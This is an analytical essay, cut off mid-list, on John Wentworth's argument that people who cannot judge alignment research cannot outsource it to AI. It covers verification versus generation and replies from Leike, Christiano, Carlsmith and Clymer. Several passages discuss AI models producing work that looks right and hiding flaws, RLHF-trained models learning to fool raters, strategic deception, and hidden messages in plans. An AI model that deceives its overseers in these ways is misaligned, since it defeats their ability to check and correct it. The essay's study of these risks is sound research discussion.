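# John Wentworth's argument against outsourcing alignment research to AI

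## The argument and its analogy with hiring experts

John Wentworth published the essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* on 9 March 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. He argues that people who cannot tell good alignment research from bad will not get good research by delegating it to an AI, and that their own understanding is the main bottleneck.

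Alignment research is the search for ways to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Some people in the field doubt that human researchers will finish this work before far more capable systems arrive, so they hope to hand much of it to AI. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* quotes Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, as saying that automated researchers could do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week".

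Wentworth approaches the question as a theorist. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan introduced him as an independent alignment researcher who works on formalising abstraction. Roughly, Wentworth wants to know why a few summary facts can stand in for a lot of detail. One of his examples, in the 2025 update of *The Plan*, is a gas, whose energy, volume and particle count are, after a short time, almost all that still helps predict its behaviour.

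### Seven red lines

The essay opens with "The Expert", a comedy sketch in which a client at a business meeting asks for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. Anderson, the supplier's expert, tries to explain that red lines need red ink and that seven lines cannot all be perpendicular to one another, but nobody understands him. His project manager has already promised the job, and when Anderson says that geometry makes it impossible, somebody tells him to ignore geometry. Eventually he offers to draw two perpendicular red lines and the rest invisibly in transparent ink. The client's side accepts, and he goes on to promise to inflate a balloon in the shape of a kitten.

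Lauris Beinerts, who made the sketch, said in British Comedy Guide's *What's it like to get 7m views on your YouTube video?* that he had adapted a story the Russian blogger Alexey Berezin wrote straight after a very similar meeting. More than six million people watched the film in its first two months, and the most popular comment was "this is about me". Plenty of viewers had evidently been in such meetings, but the video's popularity doesn't show how often outsourcing goes this way, since people with sensible clients had less reason to share it.

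Wentworth takes the terms "client" and "expert" from the sketch. The client delegates work and must judge the result, and the expert is the person or AI who does the work. When the client knows nothing, the best he hopes for is that the expert drops the incoherent parts of the request and does something sensible, or adds something silly but harmless. In worse cases, the expert may deliver work that looks right and hide its problems, which Wentworth presumes is lucrative. The client and the expert may also both wrongly believe they have understood each other, or a well-meaning expert may guess wrong about what the client really wanted.

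Set out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. When clients delegate thinking that they could not have done themselves, their own ignorance is usually what limits the result.
2. It takes some expertise to pick out a real expert. An ignorant client is at least as likely to hire somebody equally clueless, or somebody happy to brush problems under the rug.
3. A client who cannot see that the work has failed cannot improve it by trial and error.
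4. When people hand alignment research to an AI, they are the client, and probably a very ignorant one.

Wentworth concludes that the plan will benefit greatly from making the client less ignorant but only slightly from making the AI a better expert.

Wentworth expects trouble "by default", but he allows that ignorant clients sometimes notice a failed job. His argument relies heavily on the claim about trial and error. Engineers often get by with limited understanding because they can build something, watch it break and repair it. A client who can't recognize failures can't correct them this way, however many attempts the expert makes.

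### Hiring an AI

Wentworth describes several plans for having AI solve alignment. One uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a language model to write alignment research. In RLHF, human raters judge a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. Another plan lets copies of a model talk to each other and trains them to produce research jointly. Other plans are more elaborate, but he objects that all of them work on the expert and leave the client as ignorant as before.

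The premise about hiring experts applies to language models through both prompting and training. A model trained on many people's writing can imitate many of them, good and bad, and the prompt helps determine which one the user gets. Writing a prompt is therefore a little like choosing among job applicants. A user who could not identify the real alignment expert among human applicants cannot recognise a good imitation of one either, and so cannot tell whether the prompt has worked. Under RLHF, the raters make the choice, and if they cannot distinguish expert writing on alignment from confident nonsense, their ratings will reinforce both.

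The essay gives a deliberately crude example. A GPT model has proposed an action, and someone asks it, if we take that action, "will we be happy with the outcomes?" The model produces the text that would probably follow such a question on the internet, as it was trained to do. A colleague then examines the model with interpretability tools, which let researchers study what a network computes internally, and correctly reports that it is only working out what text typically comes next. Their boss hears that the model is not trying to deceive anyone and trusts the answer.

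Each observation in this story is accurate, but the conclusion is wrong. The model's answer was neither a lie nor a forecast, so it carried no information about whether anyone would be happy. Wentworth compares the boss to a programmer of old-fashioned symbolic AI who finds a node labelled "will_kill_humans", sees that its value is 99% false, and feels reassured. In his terms, the boss has unknowingly "hired" something that is neither an honest expert nor a deceptive one.

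Wentworth thinks at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment would catch this particular mistake, and he expects real failures to be subtler. The example shows how a check that looks careful can miss the point, but it can't show that such errors are typical, and he gives no cases from actual research. The example is also somewhat dated, since developers now train their models to answer questions as well as to continue text. But it is still a mistake to conclude that an answer is right because a search for deception found none.

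### Better interfaces and better clients

If the user is at fault, one response is to give the user better controls. Wentworth retells a story about a bomber whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and sat side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting their wheels by accident, until somebody put a little rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. A language model's interface might help in the same way if it looked less like a chat with a person, or printed "The mysterious pile of tensors says:" above every response (tensors are the arrays of numbers that a neural network computes with). Wentworth thinks there is room for good interface ideas, but he does not claim that these are good.

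Wentworth sees two limits to using an interface in place of expertise. Some concepts make sense only to people who have already learned several other concepts, and no screen layout removes the need to learn those first. The larger limit is that the designer has to know which mistakes users will make. For alignment research, that takes an alignment expert or someone working closely with one, so the approach still requires expertise, as well as skill in interface design.

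The pilots' mistake in the bomber story was impossible to miss, because the aircraft landed on its belly. In the GPT example, the boss is satisfied, so no designer hears that there was something to fix. Because of this difference, the bomber story is weaker evidence against Wentworth's argument than it can seem, even though adding a rubber wheel required no deep theory.

Wentworth says the best solution is for the client to understand more. This solution "degrades well", because a client with somewhat more knowledge usually does somewhat better, even without full mastery. A boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to notice the error, though not likely enough for Wentworth to find it comforting. He grants that some people know just enough to make harmful mistakes, but he blames overconfidence for this more than knowledge. He advises anyone who hopes to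 solve alignment by outsourcing it to AI to build expertise in alignment first.

If the AI's job is to align systems significantly smarter than people, Wentworth argues, the client has to understand that problem. Skill with tricks that most people expect to fail on smarter systems will not help much. He thinks the client should work on the difficult parts, to know what to ask when an AI takes them on, or to understand the AI when it replies that the request makes no sense. Wentworth admits that nobody will get very far with this, because there are no such systems to test ideas on, and by the time there are it will probably be too late. He still recommends it because, as when programmers speed up code, some progress on the bottleneck is better than almost any amount of progress elsewhere.

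Besides the four premises, this recommendation assumes that partial understanding brings partial benefit, which the essay supports only with the example of the imagined boss. The assumption is plausible, but it needs testing because partial understanding could also make a boss overconfident.

### Louis XV and the design paradox

Wentworth had already used the analogy with hiring in "What Money Cannot Buy", published on LessWrong in February 2020, which discusses goods that buyers cannot get because they cannot recognise them. His main example is Louis XV of France, one of the richest and most powerful people in the world, who died of smallpox in 1774. That same year Benjamin Jesty, a farmer in Dorset, immunised his wife and children with cowpox, a mild related disease. *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, from November 2020, retells the story and says that thousands of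 healers of every school would have offered the king some protection, but he could not tell which one worked. It adds that Jeff Bezos could probably get cancer cured in five years by spending a billion dollars the right way, but he cannot distinguish the person who knows how from the thousands who wrongly think they do.

Paul Graham, a programmer and investor, made the point about taste in his 2004 essay *Great Hackers*, where he calls it the design paradox. A company might hope to make beautiful products by hiring a great designer, but Graham argues that managers without taste cannot recognise one. They cannot rely on portfolios, because judging a portfolio takes taste, or on awards, which mostly follow fashion and schmoozing. Graham uses this to explain why American cars are ugly. Wentworth quotes the passage at length in his 2023 essay, and it is the plainest statement of his premise that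 hiring an expert takes expertise.

The smallpox story fits the argument imperfectly. Country people in Jesty's day often said that cowpox protected against smallpox, but Jesty did not publicise what he had done, and Edward Jenner developed his vaccine only in 1796. The king would have had to find an unpublished experiment on a farm in another country before he could judge it. Variolators, meanwhile, sold an older protection, a mild case of smallpox itself, which left the survivors immune. In an interview excerpt that a blog reposted as *How commercial variolators fought smallpox in the 18th century* (2025), the historian Sheilagh Ogilvie describes English village teenagers going in a group to the nearest town to pay for this before they moved to London. The teenagers were no better placed than a king to assess a medical theory, but it was normal for them to buy variolation, from a trade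 that ran on something like a franchise.

In the 1720s Thomas Nettleton, a physician in Yorkshire, compared deaths among inoculated and uninoculated people, and his letter led James Jurin to gather more data. So people who knew no medicine could and did buy protection that worked, half a century before Louis died without it. The story still illustrates how little money helps a buyer who cannot judge experts, but it is poor evidence that such a buyer must fail.

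### Does the analogy hold for people?

Readers raised a similar doubt under the 2023 essay. One objected that the argument "proves way too much". People outsource thinking successfully all the time, the commenter wrote, and most white-collar jobs consist of it. (The commenter's explanation was that confirming good work is often easier than producing it.)

Wentworth answered that in the large majority of common cases at least one of three things is true: the client could have done the work, as his own boss at a software startup could; the real aim is to keep up appearances in front of people who cannot judge the work; or the client is buying a very standardised product, such as a simple mortgage or will, which needs hardly any fresh thinking. He did not claim that outsourcing fails in all other cases, and he expected mild failures to outnumber total ones. Where outsourcing works, he credited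 standardisation and experts' ability to catch each other's errors even when clients cannot. For example, placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have at least some idea of what should work. The English variolators fit this account fairly well because they sold a routine service.

The commenter replied that Tim Cook could not do all the thinking that goes into an iPhone, the head of Boeing could not fully design a modern plane, and Elon Musk could not make a Tesla from scratch. Wentworth then refined his condition, saying that a leader need not be able to do all the work, only any single piece of it, down to the level where standard parts take over. He guessed that Steve Jobs basically could, and that this is a major reason why Apple has produced nothing comparable since Cook succeeded him. He expected that nearly everything Tesla does is something Musk knows how to do, a standard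 product, or something Tesla does very badly. Boeing, he said, has no such leader, so its planes are "probably wildly suboptimal".

This is the weakest part of his defence. He offers guesses about three companies and no evidence about any of them, and his account can fit any outcome. If a company does well, he can say its leader understood the pieces, or, if the leader plainly did not, that the product is worse than it looks. Boeing's planes do fly, and alignment research that was equally suboptimal might be well worth having. The commenter also argued that the people who would use an AI's alignment ideas are very unlike the woman who wants seven red lines. They are AI researchers and engineers, who already use ideas from other laboratories' papers that they could not easily have come up with themselves. Wentworth would ask, though, how much they know about aligning systems smarter than people.

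Wentworth gave the example of his uncle, who runs a septic business and paid a developer for a basic customer-tracking app that turned out to be a mess. By contrast, at the places Wentworth knows that make good software, most of the managers are or were software engineers. Another reader pointed out that people don't need to know how to code to see that an app is slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed and said his uncle had noticed the problems, but could not tell beforehand whether a developer was competent, and could not afford to pay for a whole app each time to find out. Wentworth also doubted that his uncle knew how much better a competent developer's app would be.

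The app supports the premise about hiring much more than the premise about trial and error. The uncle could see that the app had failed, but he ran out of money for further attempts. AI makes those attempts cheap, since a model can write a tenth version of a customer database for very little. For jobs like his, the comparison with human contractors therefore overstates the difficulty of outsourcing to AI. The hard cases are those in which the tenth version is as wrong as the first and the buyer can't see that either is wrong.

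One commenter built a general proposal on the cases where success is visible. Apollo 11 was very hard to engineer, but anyone could see that the astronauts had landed on the moon and come back. John F. Kennedy could have promised $500 million to whichever American organisation proved that it had done this, without knowing any rocketry. On this view a non-expert can outsource a project that meets three conditions:

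- it is verifiable, meaning that a non-expert can easily tell whether it succeeded;
- it is bounty-compatible, meaning that the client can describe the desired result and credibly offer a large enough reward for it;
- it is achievable, meaning that some group of experts can assemble the people and resources to do it.

The uncle, in these terms, paid for effort when he should have paid for results, and he could not have said exactly what results he wanted. The client in the sketch would probably recognize what she wanted if she saw it, but she cannot put it into words, and nobody in the meeting helps her do so. The commenter acknowledged that bounties have drawbacks. Those on existing websites for app development looked badly underspecified, and ordinary wages let an employer watch the product take shape and change the requirements along the way.

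The proposal to offer a bounty for the final result seriously weakens the premise that ignorance is usually the limit, because a client who knows almost nothing about rockets can still watch for a splashdown. The commenter who proposed it agreed that it doesn't help with alignment. Researchers have no equivalent test, bad solutions can be intuitively compelling, and the bounty would pay out only after somebody had built and run the dangerous system. The commenter still hoped to outsource smaller pieces, and tried the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which asks how to get an AI to report what it knows even when the sensors its overseers rely on may be misleading. Given about eight paragraphs of the problem description, ChatGPT proposed some solutions and then some ways to defeat them. The commenter said none of it was new, and another reader thought it illustrated Wentworth's point exactly.

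The same commenter suggested that people who could not yet check alignment itself could at least check proposed methods of verifying it. Wentworth replied by imagining the client from the sketch trying this. She does not understand lines or geometry, so she outsources the task of working out how to check drawings of lines, and intends to check the method she gets back. Wentworth said she would do better to draw some lines on a piece of paper.

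Some outsourcing fails for reasons unrelated to judging experts. The essayist Gwern argues that handing work to assistants, graduate students or people overseas is difficult because of overhead, friction, missing context and not knowing what to use them for, and thinks the same is true of AI. Gwern's test is to ask whether one could outsource the task to a human who worked for free. If not, a cleverer model may not help. This is close to Wentworth's conclusion, but the reasoning differs, because a client could be a good judge of the finished work and still find that explaining the job takes longer than doing it.

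When a reader suggested that the real trouble was people's inability to specify or verify a solution to alignment, Wentworth called the point fair. He wrote that he was fairly confident that the sketch shows something real and ubiquitous, and that outsourcing alignment research to AI is an extremely central example of it. He was less confident that his model correctly described how it works. This matters because a client needs help before the work starts if she cannot say what she wants, but after it comes back if she cannot recognise it. In the second case, how much help she needs depends on how hard finished research is to check.

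## Is checking work easier than doing it?

People who hope to hand alignment research to AI usually expect to be able to judge work that they could not produce. They rely on the principle that checking whether someone else's solution is good (verification) is easier than producing it (generation). Jan Leike gives an example in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If a language model wrote an entire codebase, people would struggle to evaluate it reliably because it might contain many subtle bugs. But if a second model pointed out a possible bug, Leike would find it much easier to decide whether the bug was real than to find it himself.

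### "Easier" and "easy"

The principle that verification is easier than generation only compares two amounts of effort. If a proof takes a year to find and a month to check, checking it is much easier than finding it, but the checker still needs a free month and enough training to read the proof. A stronger claim is that verification is easy, so that clients can generally tell good work from bad with the resources they have. People often argue for the first claim and then rely on the second.

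In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do, tasks that are about equally hard, and tasks that are harder to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. A team of engineers needs years to build a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anybody can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

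Preparation can make work easier to check. Someone with an answer key can mark a maths competition quickly, and a programmer with a good set of tests doesn't have to read every line. Wei expects AI to improve fastest on tasks with quick, objective checks, because developers can use those checks to train it. If he is right, training will help least with the parts of alignment research that nobody can check.

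A reviewer of Wentworth's 2023 essay complained that it does not fully engage with the principle that checking work is easier than doing it, which they called the main source of hope for outsourcing's supporters. The reviewer argued that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so a client can get some value from an expert "under some half-plausible conditions". If this were mostly false, the reviewer said, marketplaces of ideas would not work at all, and somebody who fully solved alignment would be no better at convincing the relevant people than somebody with a wrong solution.

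This is a good argument that people can recognise ideas they could not have come up with themselves. But a marketplace of ideas contains many experts and can be slow. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. Another of Wentworth's readers listed inventions, including zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil, that were built and sold before people recognised their problems, sometimes decades later. Correction this slow is tolerable for consumer products but much less useful to someone deciding whether to switch on a dangerous system.

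The reviewer also had doubts about outsourcing. Developers could train an AI to explain its answers as helpfully as possible, but people who can't test its alignment research won't know whether the training carries over to that research. A reckless company might also ask its own AI about alignment and then follow the reckless plans it suggests. The reviewer thought outsourcing might still be somewhat useful to a company that moved one step at a time, thought hard about each proposal and had strong guardrails against superhuman deception. Nobody yet knows how to build those guardrails, the reviewer added, so in practice this defence of the principle is fairly close to Wentworth's position.

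### NP and the halting problem

Wentworth challenges the principle's best-known theoretical support in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a very short post about computational complexity. Complexity theorists call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is, roughly, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that fast. Cook (2024) explains in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that the P = NP question is whether every problem with fast verification also has a fast solution. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no.

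Wentworth writes that people who think about this question a lot tend to develop the intuition that verification is easier than generation. For example, checking a password is easier than guessing it. But NP, a class of computational problems, by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. So the lesson is that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation", which he calls a rather less impressive claim.

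He then gives a problem for which checking a solution is harder than producing one. Some computer programs eventually halt and others run forever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

Several readers objected to the example. One pointed out that verifying a solution in NP means checking a proof that comes with it. A client can therefore demand a proof along with the program, and reject any pair whose proof is too hard to follow. Another noted that the simplest programs that halt are also simple to check, because they contain no loops or recursive calls. A third suggested what they considered a better example. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but somebody who receives only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two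 prime factors. But the first reader's answer works here too, because whoever made the number can hand over the two primes.

Wentworth is right that complexity theory gives no general reason to expect easy checking, but as his readers point out, an honest expert can often make checking easy by choosing simple work or supplying evidence with it. Some claims, though, have no short proof. One reader imagined a plan that must not contain a hidden, world-ending message. If the plan does contain one, somebody can prove it by decoding the message, but showing the client the whole plan doesn't prove that there isn't one.

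### Sending work back

One critic in the same discussion thought that most people's intuition that checking is easier than doing comes from everyday experience, not complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and users can tell that software is useful without being able to write it. The critic compared Wentworth's example of checking whether a program halts to a client's request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can meet the request by making a twelve-inch pile. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means, but the client can ask for a taller pile instead. She can also send back a program if she can't tell whether it halts.

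A defender of the post replied that this fails when the expert is an adversary. An adversary looks for work that is wrong but seems clearly right to the client, so the client won't think of sending it back. The defender also thought everyday experience was a biased sample, because work that is easy to check is the easiest to outsource and so the most likely to be profitable. In the defender's view, reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review.

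The critic answered that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating to AI requires only a meaningful probability of catching bad work. Much of this disagreement is about how bad a missed failure would be. A meaningful probability is enough if the client can survive the failures she misses and correct the AI after those she catches, but not if the first missed failure is fatal.

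The two also argued about software security. The critic agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, since a defender has to search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. But the critic argued that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, and that AI systems can point flaws out. The critic asked for an example of a vulnerability that was really hard to confirm after a correct report. The critic had found none among some results of the Underhanded C contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. Laypeople could recognise those tricks fairly quickly once somebody explained them.

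The defender said that this absence of examples was very weak evidence, because people who hear about a hard-to-confirm flaw will usually fail to confirm it and so won't count it as an example. Juries are notoriously unreliable, which suggested to the defender that ordinary people can fail to see a real hole in an argument even after a lawyer points it out. Another reader replied that juries may go wrong because courts explain the criteria badly or because jurors ignore them. The critic suggested looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and settling disputes by attacking the software.

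That answer is convincing for software, where a successful attack proves the flaw is real. It's less helpful for a claim about how a future, smarter system will behave, because nobody can safely stage the failure to prove it would happen.

Confirming one flaw is also very different from confirming that there are none. Suppose an AI reports a flaw, programmers fix it, and they repeat this until the AI has nothing more to report. The software is now better, but the programmers still need a reason to believe that no flaws remain. The reader who raised this added that two problems can each be easy to fix alone but very hard to fix together. A medical test can avoid all false positives by never giving a positive result, or all false negatives by always giving one, but avoiding both is difficult. The critic had left the discussion by then, and nobody else explained how the client would know when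 to stop.

### Chairs, fridges and Paul Christiano

In 2024 Wentworth published a post on how his views differ from those of Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. His best guess was that most of the difference came from Christiano's belief that verifying solutions is generally "easy" in some sense. He wrote that anyone who believes this should find it perfectly sensible to delegate alignment work to AI.

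Wentworth illustrated his view with items in his house, such as his keyboard, desk, flip-flops and refrigerator. He expected that if he picked one at random and researched it deeply, he would usually find that it was bad in some way he had not noticed, and that he would gladly have paid for a better one. Because buyers don't notice these defects, companies have little reason to fix them. In the comments, he gave the example of a chair, desk and screen that hold the neck at an awkward angle. The neck only hurts later, and it takes some examination to work out why. He expects outsourced alignment work to have similarly hidden defects that matter much more.

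During the discussion, Wentworth also described shopping for a fridge. He wants the one that is best by his own long-term values, but he could not write down a test for this, even with a perfect simulation of himself to consult. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that a particular fridge is best, he still couldn't use it, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof makes correct assumptions about them. One reader objected that this has little to do with NP, because nobody has stated the choice of a fridge as a formal problem, so the difficulty isn't a lack of computing power. The objection is fair, and it arguably makes the example more relevant to alignment, where researchers disagree about what a solution would have to satisfy.

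A programmer in the comments thought that whether checking work is easier than doing it depends on how much of the project is being checked. Reviewing a colleague's finished feature is much faster than writing it, but judging whether it was the right feature to build requires knowing the whole plan. To be confident about the direction of the company's product, this programmer would rather make the decision personally. Similarly, a researcher might easily check the code for an experiment but have no idea whether the results apply at all to systems smarter than people.

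Several readers said Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano's view. One wrote that Christiano doesn't think verification is easy in general, since he thinks it is hard to verify whether a job candidate is good. Another said Wentworth had replaced "verification is easier than generation" with "verification is easy", and that a fridge's hidden defects mattered only if building a better fridge from scratch was easier than noticing them.

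An earlier exchange between Wentworth and Christiano supports these complaints. Christiano said that evaluation is much easier than generation in mathematics, physics and computer science, but not much easier in fields that rest on complicated judgements. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle, depending on the kind of alignment work. Wentworth replied that the fields where evaluation is much easier are those with robust mathematical formulations of what they study, which alignment still lacks. Christiano answered that recognising a robust formulation is itself much easier than finding one, and that "not trivial" doesn't mean "as hard as generation". Christiano was defending the claim that evaluation is easier than generation, while Wentworth's 2024 post mostly argues against the stronger claim that evaluation is trivial.

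Wentworth also has a reply that does not depend on what Christiano believes. In the comments on the 2024 post, a critic accused him of treating "some properties are hard to verify" as if it meant "most important properties are hard to verify". He replied that one such property is enough: if people can survive a system only if it has that property, and they cannot verify that it does, they cannot safely outsource its alignment. His candidates include whether the system is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI, and whether its notion of "human" or "dead" extends to new situations as ours does. He added that properties that are easy to verify can generally be outsourced, so the hard ones become the main bottleneck.

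The critic answered that strategic deception covers many behaviours, some of which people can detect. By studying the simpler kinds, developers could learn to look for the more complicated ones, change how they train their models, or stop producing deceptive models until they understood more. But the critic thought this was unlikely to catch everything, because current understanding was too poor.

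Wentworth's reply is his best argument in this dispute, because it holds even if verification is nearly always easier than generation. But a client who follows his remedy and becomes somewhat better informed may still be unable to verify the one property that matters. Understanding therefore helps with this problem only if it makes that property checkable or shows developers another way to secure it.

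Wentworth thinks outsourcing might still work despite this obstacle. In the 2024 post he put "approximately-zero probability" on Christiano being basically right about verification, but a "significantly-nonzero probability" on people successfully outsourcing most alignment work to AI, though he didn't expect it to usually work. In the 2025 update of *The Plan* he said that if very capable AI is coming soon, people will need to outsource some of the work. He still expected human understanding to be the main bottleneck, partly because people will have to tell "slop from actual progress", so he planned to keep working on foundations until very late.

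### When the client is the bottleneck

The share of accepted papers that are good depends on both the reviewer and the papers submitted. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of every 100 papers are good, and a reviewer accepts 90% of good papers and 60% of bad ones. The reviewer accepts 9 good papers and 54 bad ones, so only 14% of the accepted papers are good. Ordering ten times as many papers doesn't change this percentage. The table shows how it changes when the reviewer accepts fewer bad papers or when more of the submitted papers are good, with the reviewer always accepting 90% of good papers.

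| Papers that are good | Bad papers the reviewer accepts | Accepted papers that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 14% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% |
| 90% | 60% | 93% |

Improving a reviewer helps long before the reviewer is perfect. This matters because Wentworth and Christiano had at one point narrowed their disagreement to whether evaluation is any easier than generation before the evaluator is "basically perfect at it". In the example, cutting false acceptances from 60% to 10% more than triples the share of accepted papers that are good, although only a nearly perfect reviewer gets that share above 90%.

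The last row assumes a much bigger improvement than switching to the better reviewer, so it doesn't show that improving the expert helps more. The odds that an accepted paper is good equal the odds before review, multiplied by the acceptance rate for good papers and divided by the rate for bad ones. The poor reviewer multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the better one by 9, a sixfold gain. Raising the share of good papers from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81. A sixfold gain would raise the share from 10% to 40%, and half the papers the poor reviewer accepted would then be good, the same as with the better reviewer at 10%.

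The client is therefore the bottleneck when most of the work is bad and nobody can reliably improve it. Better checking adds less if most of the work is good. When 90% of papers are good, the improved reviewer raises the share from 93% to 99%. Wentworth's conclusion that a better expert helps only slightly doesn't follow from the arithmetic alone. He also needs his premise that a client who can't judge the work can't reliably hire a better expert.

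RLHF makes that premise more plausible, because a model trained on this reviewer's verdicts may learn to write bad papers that the reviewer likes. If the reviewer comes to accept 90% of the bad papers as well, reviewing achieves nothing and only 10% of accepted papers are good. Developers might avoid this by training the model on tasks with reliable checks, but then they depend on its good habits carrying over to research that lacks such checks.

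How reliable the accepted papers need to be depends on how the client uses them. Someone looking for promising ideas could do well if 50% of them are right, since she can test the ideas further. But a plan that needs ten accepted papers to all be right has only about an even chance of working if 93% of accepted papers are right, assuming the errors are independent.

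## How supporters of automated alignment research reply

### A minimal viable product

In 2022 Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed that researchers build an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, instead of trying to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. The system would then help people align more capable ones. He called it a "minimal viable product", a start-up term for the simplest useful version of a product. Leike reasoned that people might be able to build such a system even if they couldn't find a complete solution.

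The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work much faster and try many ideas in parallel. It also would not need the open internet or have to tell its users everything it knew, as long as it was sometimes helpful. Leike wondered what the best of a million alignment ideas from a future language model would look like. But he saw a serious drawback in automating experimental alignment work, which is much like other machine learning work day to day. An AI that could do it might speed up AI progress even more than alignment, though he thought companies would probably automate machine learning research anyway.

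Leike, who originated the plan, already accepted part of Wentworth's premise. In the discussion of his post, he said that wrongly accepting bad proposals matters much more than wrongly rejecting good ones, because more computing power can be used to produce other good ones. He thought it unlikely that unaided people could reject every bad proposal, though he wasn't certain they would fail with the first systems that could do useful alignment research. He was more optimistic about people who had AI help to find flaws.

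OpenAI adopted a version of the plan in 2023. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever would take four years to build a trustworthy human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic wrote that leading laboratories may eventually let AI agents automate alignment research. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that companies expect agents to develop their own successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028, although company leaders admit that no laboratory has solved alignment "to a sufficient degree".

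### Would people do better on their own?

Leike argued in his post that if people can't judge an AI's alignment proposals, even with AI help, they will also struggle to decide which human proposals to adopt. A commenter under Wentworth's essay made the same point by comparing Plan A, in which humans solve alignment, with Plan B, in which they outsource it to AI. If people are too incompetent to recognise a good idea, the commenter wrote, both plans are doomed, so their incompetence is no argument for Plan A.

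Wentworth accepts that people who know too little to outsource alignment today also know too little to solve it today, but he answers that they can get better at both by studying the problem. One reader defended him by saying that people who favour Plan B are usually trying to avoid the hard parts of the problem. A supporter of automation replied that this wasn't true in their own case, because they wanted people to do alignment research now, partly to automate it better later.

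That supporter and Wentworth recommend much the same thing. Wentworth claims that people can't yet judge alignment research well, whereas the parity argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks they will never be able to.

Learning to judge solutions may be most of the work. In the discussion of Leike's plan, Paul Christiano said that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one. A commenter guessed in reply that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning what makes a cipher good, such as which attacks it must withstand. Christiano may well be right about people who already have that knowledge, but alignment researchers are still acquiring the equivalent for their own field.

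The parity argument also assumes that human and AI proposals are equally hard to judge. Another reader used invented numbers to illustrate why they may not be. Suppose that 2^200 possible documents would look promising to a reviewer, and that 2^100 of them are correct. A promising document chosen at random is then almost certainly wrong. Researchers trying to find the truth do much better, because they consider only a tiny part of the promising set, and the reader assumed that most of that part is correct. An AI that chooses documents only for looking promising has no such advantage. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) supports automation, but he concedes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, and that they may not have such evidence about an AI.

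The supporter who wanted people to do alignment research today also argued that if current researchers would succeed given a lot more time, they would be reasonably likely to succeed with a lot of roughly human-level AIs. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives a strong version, in which developers run 10,000 emulations of the most competent and trustworthy researchers at ten times human speed, producing 100,000 years of research every year. Carlsmith adds that building a human-level alignment researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could build the researcher first and then have its help.

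This argument depends heavily on the AIs being trustworthy. Emulations of honest people would presumably report what they found, but a model that developers have trained to please its raters might not. Extra time would also help today's researchers partly because they would learn more themselves. When thousands of AIs do the research, the people in charge learn only what the AIs can explain, so they must follow the explanations or trust the AIs. The supporter acknowledged that future alignment research might need skills so different that today's best researchers could not assess it, and that some research must be done in sequence, although faster AIs would help with that.

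A laboratory might also be unable to use so much labour. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, criticises the assumption that alignment research will speed up as AI becomes more capable. Some forecasters infer from this assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6–12 months. The paper argues that the main obstacles are structural and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. Carlsmith worries about similar practical problems, since alignment is a young field with few examples to train on and few experts to give feedback, and companies may not provide enough time, staff or computing power. These problems are reasons to prepare early, whether or not Wentworth is right about judgement.

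### Training AIs to seek the truth

Joshua Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, answers Wentworth by name. He summarises the worry of Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent critic of the plan, as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI to do this research because they can't do it themselves, so an AI they train may simply repeat their bad opinions. Clymer suggests that developers grade how an AI reaches its conclusions, not whether they agree with them. His example goes roughly as follows:

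1. Developers give AI agents research questions and score them on such things as how they respond to evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties.
2. They choose questions on which the graders have no strong opinions. "How will student loan policies affect university enrollment?" is better than "should guns be legalized?"
3. They train several agents under slightly different conditions, to reduce the effect of any one grader's bias.
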